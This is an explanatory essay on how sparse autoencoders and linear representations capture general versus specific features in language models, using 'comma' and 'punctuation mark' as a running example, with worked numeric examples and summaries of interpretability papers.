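# General and specific features in language models: what makes "comma" a lower-level feature than "punctuation mark", and whether sparse autoencoders recover the relation

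## Features, activations and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a language model represents internally, such as "this token is a comma". Every comma is also a punctuation mark, so in a model that represents both properties, "comma" is the more specific feature, which researchers call lower-level. The main tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simpler network that researchers train on the language model's internal numbers. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) uses commas and punctuation marks to illustrate a weakness of SAEs. As an SAE grows, the general feature can go missing while the specific ones remain.

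### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, based partly on earlier tokens. This running vector is called the residual stream. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses 10,000 as a round figure for its length. In the Qwen models for which *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides sparse autoencoders, the length is between 2,048 and 5,120.

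A token's activation at a given layer is the vector of $n$ numbers that represents the token there. Each activation is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, called the activation space. Because the layers mix in information from the context, commas in different sentences have different activations. Finding out whether the model represents "punctuation mark" therefore requires looking for something that the activations of commas, semicolons and question marks share.

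### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, the thing they share is a direction. An activation that lies far along the direction for "furriness", to take the example in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), represents the input as strongly furry. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the idea as a sum:

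$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ a constant vector, $d_i$ a unit vector in the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ the feature's strength on this input. The model may need many layers of nonlinear computation to detect that a comma separates two items of a list. Only the last step, storing the result by adding a vector, is linear.

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) presents the two main forms of evidence. Some concepts correspond to constant offsets. For example, the vector from "woman" to "man" is roughly the vector from "queen" to "king". Other concepts can be detected with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on labelled activations. To probe for "punctuation mark", one collects activations of punctuation marks and of other tokens, then fits a vector $w$ and a constant $c$ so that $w \cdot x + c$ is positive when the activation $x$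 comes from a punctuation mark and negative when it comes from another token.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. Transformer language models place the days of the week on a circle, and some place the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because showing that one feature is not a direction does not rule out that others are.

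Whether a linear probe succeeds also depends on which property it is trained to detect. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black stone" and "white stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. So whether a model has a punctuation direction has to be checked case by case and can't be inferred from the general hypothesis.

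"Feature" has no agreed definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single coordinate of a layer). They leaned towards the third without committing to it. None of the three specifies how general a feature should be. "Punctuation mark", "comma" and "comma before a quotation" are all understandable, and a large enough network might have a neuron for each.

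### More features than dimensions

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably represents far more properties than its activations have dimensions. However, the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks use such directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. This causes some interference, because an activation along one direction also registers slightly along its neighbours. The researchers trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon.

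Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work out a still smaller case. Take two features that are each 0 or 1, independently, with probability $p$ of being 1, and store both in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second makes a mistake only when both are present, because they then cancel to zero. That happens with probability $p^2$, and the share of each feature's variance that the decoder recovers is

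$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is about 0.95 when each feature occurs on one token in twenty. The best purely linear decoder recovers one half, however rare the features are. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

This arrangement works because the two features rarely occur together. But every comma is a punctuation mark, so if a model stored "comma" and "punctuation mark" as an opposed pair, the two features would cancel each other whenever a comma appeared. A model has to store a general feature and its special cases some other way.

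Superposition also explains why researchers cannot identify features by examining individual neurons. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If features are directions that span multiple neurons, researchers need a method for finding those directions.

### The sparse autoencoder

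An SAE takes an activation $x$, converts it into a longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ belongs to one latent, the basic unit of the SAE. A latent fires when its entry $f_i(x)$ is above zero. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, which, together with a bias, determines when the latent fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $f(x)$ to zero. The number of latents is the dictionary width, and the average number of latents active per token is the L0, so a lower L0 means a sparser autoencoder.

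Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small. In the classic form the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty on latent activity, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Ideally the penalty would count active latents, but a count gives no gradient for training, so the penalty uses the sum of their values instead. An SAE could reduce this sum by shrinking all its latent values and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate, so designers usually fix the length of each decoder direction at one.

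The common variants differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and relies on the L1 penalty, which has the side effect of pulling every active latent towards zero.
- A TopK SAE, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models up to GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token and needs no penalty.
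- A BatchTopK SAE, due to Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that a difficult token may use more latents than an easy one. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.

The dictionaries have grown quickly. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. The *Qwen-Scope* autoencoders have roughly 32,000 to 128,000 latents and an L0 of 50 or 100. At the smallest size and an L0 of 50, about one latent in 650 is active on a given token.

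An SAE learns its latents without labels. After training, researchers inspect the texts on which a latent fires and give it a name such as "comma".

### A comma in three dimensions

Suppose a model whose activations have only three numbers. It represents "punctuation mark" along $p = (1,0,0)$, whatever further distinguishes a comma along $c = (0,1,0)$, and whatever further distinguishes a question mark along $q = (0,0,1)$. A comma has the activation

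$$x = 2p + c = (2, 1, 0).$$

A question mark is $2p + q = (2,0,1)$, and a semicolon is $2p = (2,0,0)$ because this small model has no extra direction for it.

Suppose a ReLU SAE has two latents. The first has $p$ as both its encoder and its decoder direction, the second has $c$, and all biases are zero. On the comma, the encoder computes $p \cdot x = 2$ and $c \cdot x = 1$. Both values are positive, so both latents fire, and the decoder returns $2p + 1c = (2,1,0)$, a perfect reconstruction. On the semicolon, only the first latent fires, and the reconstruction is again perfect. On the question mark, only the first latent fires, but no latent represents $q$, so the SAE returns $(2,0,0)$, with a squared error of 1. If the three tokens are equally common, the L0 is $4/3$.

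The L1 penalty shrinks the latents even in this example. With $\lambda = 0.1$, reconstructing the comma exactly gives zero error and a penalty of $0.1 \times (2+1) = 0.3$. Lowering the latents to 1.95 and 0.95 adds an error of 0.005 but cuts the penalty to 0.29, for a total of 0.295, so training leads to a slightly inaccurate reconstruction. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ and the same directions would avoid the shrinkage but make a worse mistake. It would keep only the larger value and return $(2,0,0)$, leaving the comma indistinguishable from a semicolon.

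Ablation is the standard test of what a latent does. The researcher sets a latent to zero, which removes its contribution $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the activation, then runs the rest of the model and measures the change in the output. In the example, ablating the first latent on the comma turns $(2,1,0)$ into $(0,1,0)$. In real models, the output measure has to suit the question. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked models for the first letter of a word and compared the model's score for the correct letter with its mean score for the other letters, before and after the ablation.

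### A latent is not a feature

In the example, each latent matches one of the model's directions only because the example was constructed that way. The loss is lower when the error is low and few latents are active, but it doesn't refer to the model's features. Other dictionaries can therefore do as well or better, such as one with a latent that fires only on commas and adds all of $(2,1,0)$ by itself. This is how a general feature drops out of large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues note the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a latent for every direction, but would reveal no structure.

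A feature belongs to the language model, while a latent belongs to the SAE and may or may not match a feature. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, as do Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) in *Beyond a Bag of Features* and the glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). However, Bricken and colleagues call the learned directions features, and *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknowns, uses "feature" for the unit of the SAE and "concept" for the property of the input. A sentence such as "the punctuation feature does not fire on this comma" can therefore mean either that the SAE's dictionary has a gap or that the model itself fails to treat the comma as punctuation.

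A latent has both a firing pattern and a decoder direction, so it can also match a feature in one and not the other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the two are independent, even in SAEs with perfect reconstruction. Two latents can share a decoder direction and never fire together, or fire in exact proportion and have orthogonal decoder directions. Searching an SAE for "the punctuation latent" by direction may therefore find a different latent than searching by firing pattern.

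Trained SAEs depart from this simple picture. Bolik and colleagues reasoned that a yellow shovel is still fully a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should stay active on "yellow shovel". In a synthetic setting with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs behaved roughly additively in this sense. In real language models, adding a compatible adjective switched off some of the latents that had been active on the noun. The model may still represent the noun's properties when these latents are off, though part of the loss may reflect real changes in how the model handles the phrase. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence that does not pass through the SAE, such as a linear probe on the activations. Even a successful probe shows only that a property can be read from the activations. Shi and colleagues consider this much weaker evidence than showing that the model uses the property,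 which requires an intervention.

Researchers have not settled whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Bricken and colleagues left this open, though they took the recurrence of similar features across different models as a sign that features exist beyond any one model. The relation between "comma" and "punctuation mark" can be studied without an answer, but doing so raises three narrower questions. What must hold between two features in a model for one to be lower-level than the other? How can a researcher find such pairs among many thousands of unlabeled latents? When an SAE has a latent that looks like "punctuation mark", does that latent fire on commas?

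## What it means for one feature to be lower-level than another

Chanin and colleagues give the standard definition of a lower-level feature. Feature 2 is a child of feature 1, and feature 1 is its parent, if feature 1 is present whenever feature 2 is. They write this as the implication $f_2 \Rightarrow f_1$.

Two features form a hierarchy when the child is never present without the parent. Let $p_{11}$ be the share of tokens on which both features are present, $p_{10}$ the share with only the parent, $p_{01}$ the share with only the child, and $p_{00}$ the share with neither. The definition requires $p_{01} = 0$. For "punctuation mark" and "comma", $p_{01}$ is the share of tokens that are commas but not punctuation marks. The condition doesn't refer to meaning, so it may not capture what people mean when they call one concept more general than another.

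### Three other meanings of "low-level"

The parent-child relation holds between two features of the same activation, so it doesn't depend on the layer. For example, Chanin and colleagues found latents for "starts with S" and for the word "short" in a single SAE, at layer 3 of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. In image recognition, by contrast, researchers often call edges and colours low-level because a network's early layers detect them. A lower-level feature may even need more computation than its parent. A model can recognize a comma from the token alone, but it needs context to recognize a comma before a quotation.

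"Low-level" can also mean concerned with surface form, such as spelling, rather than meaning. The feature "starts with S" is purely about spelling, yet it is the parent of "short".

Rarity is easier to confuse with the hierarchical sense, because the two are connected. Every occurrence of a child feature is also an occurrence of its parent, so the child can't be more common than the parent. But a rare feature needn't be a child of a more common one. Semicolons are rarer than commas but aren't a kind of comma. Chanin and colleagues built an artificial data set with one feature present on 25% of inputs and three others present on 5% each. They made one of the three a child of the common feature by having it appear only alongside that feature, and left the other two independent.

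### From pairs to a graph

A partial order is a relation that ranks some pairs of things and can leave others unranked. *Aspects of the Taxonomic Relation in the Biomedical Domain* (Burgun and Bodenreider, 2001) lists the three properties it needs: reflexivity (everything stands in the relation to itself), transitivity (if A stands in the relation to B and B to C, then A does to C) and antisymmetry (two different things never stand in the relation to each other).

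Implication between features is reflexive and transitive. For example, every comma before a quotation is a comma, and every comma is a punctuation mark, so every comma before a quotation is a punctuation mark. Antisymmetry can fail, because two features with different meanings may be present on exactly the same tokens and so imply each other. Merging such features into a single node makes implication a partial order.

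If we then draw an arrow from each parent to each of its children, we get a directed acyclic graph, meaning that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. It is usually not a tree, because a feature can have several parents. For example, the word "Lily" is a female name, the name of a flower and a word starting with L. None of these properties implies another, since "Emma" has only the first, "tulip" only the second and "lamp" only the third. The three parents of "Lily" therefore can't all lie on one branch of a tree. This assumes that the features describe the word itself. If the model instead represents how the word is used in a particular sentence, the "Lily" in "Lily laughed" is a name and not a flower, so it has only two of these parents.

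Some concepts have no proper place in a tree. Burgun and Bodenreider examined the Semantic Network of the US National Library of Medicine, which sorts medical concepts into 134 types arranged in trees. The subtypes of "Animal" were supposed to cover all animals, but 41 concepts were placed directly under "Animal" rather than in a subtype. Some of them, such as "male animal" and "transgenic animal", cut across the subtypes.

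A feature can also have several parents where the human categories form a tree. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, looked for the latents that best cover each first letter and each two-letter beginning. The latents for letters responded to a letter near the start of a word, not only in first place. Words beginning with "tw" therefore tend to fall under the latents for both T and W.

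The full graph contains many redundant arrows. For example, an arrow runs from "punctuation mark" to "comma before a quotation", although a route through "comma" already connects them. Transitive reduction removes every arrow between two features that a longer route also connects. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. For a chain of ten nested features, it cuts 45 arrows to 9, and following the remaining arrows recovers the rest. What counts as a direct parent therefore depends on which other features are in the graph. Adding "punctuation mark inside a sentence", for instance, would remove the arrow from "punctuation mark" to "comma".

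### From inclusion to abstraction

Researchers who find that one feature includes all the cases of another usually conclude that it is more abstract. For commas, the argument has four premises:

1. In the data, every comma is a punctuation mark.
2. This is no accident of the data, because any comma would be a punctuation mark.
3. Some punctuation marks are not commas.
4. A property that must be present wherever another is, and is also present elsewhere, is a more abstract version of it.

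If all four hold, "punctuation mark" is a more abstract version of "comma". Each of them can fail for some pair of features.

Whether every comma is a punctuation mark depends on how we define the two features. If "comma" means the character and "punctuation mark" means a mark that structures a sentence, then commas in numbers like "1,000" are exceptions, because they only group digits. We can remove these exceptions by widening the parent to "punctuation character" or narrowing the child to "comma that separates parts of a sentence". Each definition describes a different feature, and we can only tell from the model's activations which of them, if any, the model represents.

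If we allow exceptions and say only that commas are *generally* punctuation marks, the relation may no longer be transitive. Burgun and Bodenreider describe this problem in a medical vocabulary that classed Addison's disease as an autoimmune disease, which is true of many cases. Tuberculous Addison's disease is a form of Addison's disease, so by transitivity it should be autoimmune, but its cause is tuberculosis.

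A high threshold doesn't solve this. Suppose A is present on 100 tokens and B on 10,000, with B present on 95 of A's tokens and C on 9,500 of B's. Both links hold in 95% of cases. But the 95 tokens that A shares with B may all be among the 500 where B is present without C, and C may also be absent from A's other five tokens. A and C would then never occur together. A path from C to A in a graph built with a threshold therefore doesn't show that C includes A. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at 70%, so each of their links has to be interpreted separately.

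One feature can imply another merely because of what a corpus happens to contain. Suppose that the only Welsh text in a corpus consists of weather reports. "Welsh" then implies "weather report" on every token, though adding one Welsh recipe would end the relation. If all the weather reports are also in Welsh, the two features apply to the same tokens, and the partial order treats them as one feature despite their different meanings. Grandien and colleagues, who built hierarchies from the latents of SAEs trained on images, report that a typical failure is grouping features that only happen to occur together. Their method draws an arrow when one latent is usually active whenever another is, so it would link "Welsh" to "weather report" just as it would link "comma" to "punctuation mark".

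**Parents that are present almost everywhere.** A feature present on 99.9% of tokens is likely to be present wherever a rare feature occurs, even if the two are unrelated. If the rare feature occurs 100 times, the probability that the common one is present every time is $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.90. If a feature is present on every token, every other feature implies it. Some of these universal features are abstract, such as "is a token", which is necessarily true of commas but doesn't distinguish them from any other token. Others, such as "is in English" in an English corpus, are universal only because of the choice of corpus.

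Zhang and colleagues tested how often inclusion between latents means that one concept is a kind of the other. They used 36 SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B and about 169,000 vocabulary items, each presented in a short prompt. For each latent, they found the smallest latent that fired on at least 70% of the same items. A second language model then wrote a short rule for each latent in the pair, such as "starts with b", from examples of what the latent did and did not fire on. A pair passed if, on new items, the broader latent's rule matched the narrower latent's cases and the narrower latent's rule did not match the broader latent's other cases. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN came under a latent for news media.

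| Share of items on which the broader latent fires | Pairs tested | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1 to 10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

When the researchers replaced the broader latent with another of the same size, no pair passed. So inclusion is some evidence that one feature is a kind of another, provided that the broader latent is fairly specific. However, 87% of the narrower latents were included in a broader latent that fired on over 10% of the items. The 3% figure probably makes these broad latents look worse than they are. The rules written for them accepted only 17% of those latents' remaining cases, so many pairs may have failed because no short rule describes the broader latent, whether or not it represents something abstract.

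### Kinds, parts and spellings

A property that includes every case of another isn't always more abstract, even when the inclusion holds by necessity. Every comma must have the property "is a comma or the word Tuesday", and so must every "Tuesday". This property has more cases than "comma", but it isn't a more abstract version of it, because its cases have nothing in common beyond being on the list. This matters for SAEs because a latent can fire on several unrelated things.

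A stricter definition considers the conditions that make up a concept as well as its cases. According to the reference entry *Generic relation*, A is a kind of B if the content of A includes everything in the content of B plus at least one further distinguishing characteristic. A rough test of this is to complete the sentence "an A is a B that ...". A comma is a punctuation mark that separates items or clauses, but the only way to define it as a kind of "comma or Tuesday" is to add that it is a comma.

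Early AI researchers ran into the same problem decades ago with semantic networks, which stored knowledge as graphs of concepts connected by links labelled "is-a". Brachman (1983), in *What is-a is and isn't*, catalogued the things people meant by the label and proposed replacing it with its separate components. Burgun and Bodenreider list six of his meanings, including subset, kind and conceptual containment. A subset link requires only that all commas be punctuation marks, while conceptual containment requires that being a punctuation mark be part of what it is to be a comma. The implication between features corresponds to the subset link, but people often read it as one of the stronger relations.

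Mixing the meanings produces false conclusions. WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, connects each word to a more general one, called its hypernym. In the version that Burgun and Bodenreider cite, fever was a symptom, a symptom was evidence, evidence was information, information was cognition, and cognition was a psychological feature. Most of these links are plausible on their own, but together they imply that a raised body temperature is a psychological feature. Calling fever a symptom describes its role in a diagnosis, not what fever is.

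Ontogenesis (2010), a site about building formal classifications, warns that people easily mistake "part of", "member of" and "instance of" for "is-a". In database design, Smith and Smith's *Data base Abstractions* treats "part of" and "is-a" as two kinds of abstraction. The first is aggregation, which combines related objects into a whole, and the second is generalization, which replaces a class of objects with a generic one. Both relations are reflexive, antisymmetric and transitive, so these properties can't be used to distinguish them.

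Grandien and colleagues deliberately define their hierarchies broadly enough to include both "tennis is a sport" and "a tennis racket is an aspect of tennis". The first passes the sentence test, but the second fails because a racket is not a kind of tennis. For parts and wholes, the direction of the implication depends on what one counts. If the unit is the token, every closing quotation mark belongs to a quotation, so the whole is the parent of the part. The relation reverses if the unit is the sentence, because every sentence that contains a quotation in quotation marks also contains a quotation mark.

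Whether "short" is a lower-level feature than "starts with S" depends on what "short" stands for. The written word "short" passes the test because it starts with S and continues with "hort". The concept of having little length fails, because it can also be expressed by words that don't start with S, such as the French "court". Language models do seem to have features that span languages. Zhang and colleagues found latents that fired on "home" together with "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause". The English word "home" implies "starts with H", but a latent like that does not, because it also fires on "zuhause".

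A parent feature can also group children that have little in common besides a word. Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, and found a latent for "pool" whose children were latents for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Another latent grouped angels with birds, presumably because both have wings. A person wouldn't choose either similarity as the basis for a classification.

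### Features that overlap

Many pairs of features overlap without either including the other. The comma in "1,000" is both a "comma" and a "character inside a number". But most commas are outside numbers, and most characters inside numbers are digits, so neither feature is lower-level. Zhang and colleagues describe a trained SAE in which one latent fired on words with an S near the start and another fired on words that contain "st" anywhere, such as "isStatic" and "RestController". Both concepts fit "stasis", but only 56% of the items on which the second latent fired began with S.

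Where two features overlap, their shared cases form a child of both. A comma inside a number is both a kind of comma and a kind of numerical character. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of latents that fired together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For 31% of the pairs, a short rule described the shared cases well. For example, a latent for ancient peoples and places and a latent for words meaning "outdated" both fired on words such as "fossil" and "antiquity". Hardly any of these intersections had their own latent, so a dictionary can have latents for both parents but none for their child.

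Inclusion ranks two concepts only when one is a special case of the other, so the order also leaves unranked many pairs that people would rank without hesitation. For example, "justice" is more abstract than "brick" in the everyday sense, but the order doesn't rank them because neither is a special case of the other.

### In the corpus, in the concept or in the model

Chanin and colleagues treat a feature as both a human concept and something that the model represents. They say that the parent "must" be present with the child, and in their proofs they express this as a zero probability that the child occurs without the parent in a data set. The inclusion may therefore hold among the tokens of a corpus, between two concepts whatever the corpus, or between two things that a model represents, and these are three different claims.

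The corpus matters most for predicting what an SAE will learn. An SAE is trained only on the activations it receives, so it can't distinguish an implication that must hold from one that happens to hold throughout the corpus. Chanin and colleagues' proof that an SAE can lower its loss by letting a child's latent take over from the parent's relies on the probabilities above and some assumptions about the feature vectors, not on what the features mean. If a model had one direction for "Welsh" and another for "weather report", an SAE trained on the corpus with Welsh weather reports could lower its loss in the same way as with commas and punctuation marks.

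Calling one feature a *kind* of another is justified only if the first concept falls under the second. Even then, the model may not represent the parent whenever it represents the child. Every Indonesian verb with the prefix "ber-" begins with B, yet Zhang and colleagues found that the latent covering most words beginning with B did not fire on many of these verbs. Across the letters with such a broad latent, a linear probe identified the first letter of a median of 97% of the words on which the latent fired, but a median of only 36% of the words it missed. Since the probe works on the model's activations directly, the SAE can't fully explain the misses. The model itself seems to represent the first letter of the missed words only weakly.

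Establishing the relation inside the model requires an intervention, such as adding the model's "comma" direction to the activation of another token and checking whether later layers also begin to process that token as punctuation. If they do, the relation is part of the model's computation. Otherwise, the two features might only respond to the same tokens.

Inclusion between latents is weaker evidence still, because the SAE can create it. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on points from overlapping clusters in a plane, none of which was a special case of another. For each cluster, they took the region where all the latents covering it were active. The region for an inner cluster contained 92 to 95% of its outward neighbour, compared with 70 to 73% in the other direction, so someone who saw only the latents could have inferred a hierarchy that was not in the data.

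### Features with strengths

So far, a feature has been either present or absent, but features in a model's activations have strengths. There are at least two ways to extend the definition to cover this. The simpler one is to count a feature as present when its strength is above a chosen threshold, but whether the implication holds can then depend on the threshold. In one experiment, Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, so that an input could contain the child at strength 1.00 and the parent at 0.75. With a threshold of zero, both are present and the implication holds, but raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves only the child present, so the implication fails.

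The other way is to require the parent to be at least as strong as the child on every input. Grandien and colleagues expect this to hold only on average over the data. They treat strength as the amount of evidence for a concept, and by that measure the child may reasonably be stronger in some cases. For example, a model may be sure that a picture shows a racket (the child) without knowing whether it is for tennis or squash (the possible parents), or sure that it shows an egg without being sure that the egg came from a chicken.

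However, if strength measured the probability the model assigns to a concept, a true implication could have no such exceptions. If every case of the child is a case of the parent, the parent is at least as probable as the child. The model can assign "egg" a higher probability than "chicken" only because some eggs are not chicken eggs, so "egg" does not imply "chicken". The exceptions that Grandien and colleagues allow therefore arise because some links hold only typically, not because strengths are graded.

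Strength may also measure something other than probability. In the three-dimensional example from the previous section, a comma had the activation $2p + c$, so the parent's strength was 2 and the child's was 1. If we replace $c$ with a vector $c'$ a quarter as long, the same activation is $2p + 4c'$, and the child appears twice as strong as the parent. Giving all the vectors length one removes this choice of scale. The strengths then measure how far the activation extends along each direction, and which is greater depends on where the model places "comma" in relation to "punctuation mark".

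## How language models represent general and specific concepts

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue that, under idealized conditions, a model's vector for "comma" should be its vector for "punctuation mark" plus a second vector at right angles to it. This second vector, the refinement direction, leads from the parent concept to the child. Neither their argument nor their experiments use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so they give an independent idea of what an SAE should find.

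### Giving a concept a length

The argument concerns the last step of a language model, which turns an activation into probabilities for the next token. Every token $y$ in the vocabulary has a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$, its unembedding. The dot product of this vector with the final activation $\lambda(x)$ is the token's logit, and the probabilities follow from the logits:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y'))}$$

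In this setting, a concept is a property of the next token. "Punctuation mark" corresponds to the set of all punctuation tokens, and "comma" corresponds to a subset of that set.

Under Park and colleagues' definition, a direction represents "punctuation mark" if moving the activation along it makes punctuation more likely without changing any property that can vary independently of punctuation, such as the language of the text. The move must also leave the relative probabilities of different punctuation marks unchanged. If it made commas more likely relative to full stops, the direction would represent a mixture of "punctuation mark" and "comma".

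Moving along a direction raises each token's logit in proportion to that token's dot product with the direction. All punctuation tokens must therefore have the same dot product $b$ with it, or the move would change the relative probabilities of commas and full stops. All other tokens must also share one value, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. Park and colleagues take $b$ as the length of the concept's vector. Subtracting the "punctuation mark" vector from the "comma" vector requires both to have definite lengths. Park and colleagues expect training to produce values narrowly scattered around $b$ and zero, not exactly equal to them.

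### Commas and full stops in two dimensions

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens: a comma at $(1,1)$, a full stop at $(1,-1)$ and the word "the" at $(0,0)$. The vector for "punctuation mark" is $(1,0)$. Its dot product is 1 with each mark and 0 with "the", and its length is 1, as the definition requires. The vector for "comma" is $(1,1)$, which has a dot product of 2 with the comma and 0 with the other two tokens. The vector for "full stop" is $(1,-1)$.

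In a context where the three tokens are equally likely, adding the punctuation vector raises the comma and the full stop from 33% to 42% each and lowers "the" to 16%. The two marks stay equally likely. The refinement direction for "comma" is

$$(1,1) - (1,0) = (0,1),$$

and adding this instead gives 67% for the comma, 9% for the full stop and 24% for "the". The total for punctuation also rises, from 67% to 76%. So changing the general concept leaves the choice among its kinds alone, but changing the kind can still affect the general concept.

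The punctuation vector and the refinement direction are orthogonal, since $(1,0) \cdot (0,1) = 0$. This is because the two marks have the same dot product with the punctuation vector, so the difference between them has no component along it. Orthogonality also depends on the punctuation vector's length. If that vector were $(2,0)$, the refinement would be $(-1,1)$, and their dot product would be $-2$. The comma vector itself lies at 45 degrees to the punctuation vector.

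Park and colleagues prove that orthogonality also holds for longer chains of concepts and for contrasts between concepts. The vector from "organism" to "animal" is orthogonal to the vector from "animal" to "mammal", and the difference between "animal" and "plant" is orthogonal to the difference between "bird" and "mammal".

**Which right angle?** Angles in a model's vector space depend on a choice of coordinates that the model's behaviour doesn't settle. If we double the first coordinate of every token and halve the first coordinate of every final activation, all the logits stay the same. But the comma and the full stop are now at $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, and their dot product has changed from 0 to 3. Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which concepts that can vary freely, such as gender and language, are orthogonal. They estimate these coordinates by whitening, which subtracts the average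 token vector and rescales the space so that the vocabulary is equally spread in all directions:

$$g(y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma])$$

This works only at the last layer, where the model applies the vocabulary vectors. Park and colleagues leave open which coordinates are right for internal layers. SAEs usually decompose internal layers, so ordinary dot products between SAE features may not show the orthogonality even if the model has it.

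**Sibling concepts.** Park and colleagues represent a set of alternatives, such as {comma, full stop, question mark}, by the smallest convex shape that contains the vectors of its members. In their poster *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* (2024), they state that this shape is a simplex if the model can produce every possible probability distribution over the members. A simplex is a line segment for two members, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

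If the question mark in this example were at $(1,0)$, halfway between the comma and the full stop, its logit would always be the average of theirs. It could never be the most likely of the three, so the model could not give it a high probability in any context. To avoid this, the question mark has to lie off the line through the other two, so the three points form a triangle.

### What the WordNet experiment measured

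Park and colleagues tested the theory mainly on Gemma-2B, whose vocabulary of 256,000 tokens has vectors of 2,048 dimensions. They took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, keeping only those with at least 50 words in the vocabulary. The words for "animal" included everything that WordNet lists below it at any depth. For each concept $w$, they estimated a vector from the whitened vectors $g_w$ of its words:

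$$\bar\ell_w = (\tilde g_w \cdot \mathbb{E}[g_w])\,\tilde g_w, \qquad \tilde g_w \propto \mathrm{Cov}(g_w)^{\dagger}\,\mathbb{E}[g_w]$$

The direction $\tilde g_w$ is the average of the words' vectors, with less weight on directions in which those vectors differ from one another. The factor in front of $\tilde g_w$ sets the length of the resulting vector.

The researchers first checked that such vectors exist. They fitted each vector to 70% of its concept's words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for everything else. The held-out words scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored about 0, so the result depends on which vector belongs to which word.

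Next they added the difference between two parent vectors to the activation. Adding "animal" minus "plant" raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 on average, but changed the log-odds between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. Adding "contestant" minus "scientist" changed the log-odds between the parents by 14.42 and between the children "athlete" and "player" by −0.15. The change in log-odds varied across individual mammal and reptile words, with a standard deviation of 1.22.

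Calling this an "intervention" overstates how much it tests the model. At the last layer, the change in log-odds is just the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two token vectors, so it is the same in every context and can be computed without running the model. The test confirms that the vocabulary vectors have the right geometry and that an activation shifted in this way would change the output. It does not show whether the earlier layers ever produce such shifts when the model processes text about animals.

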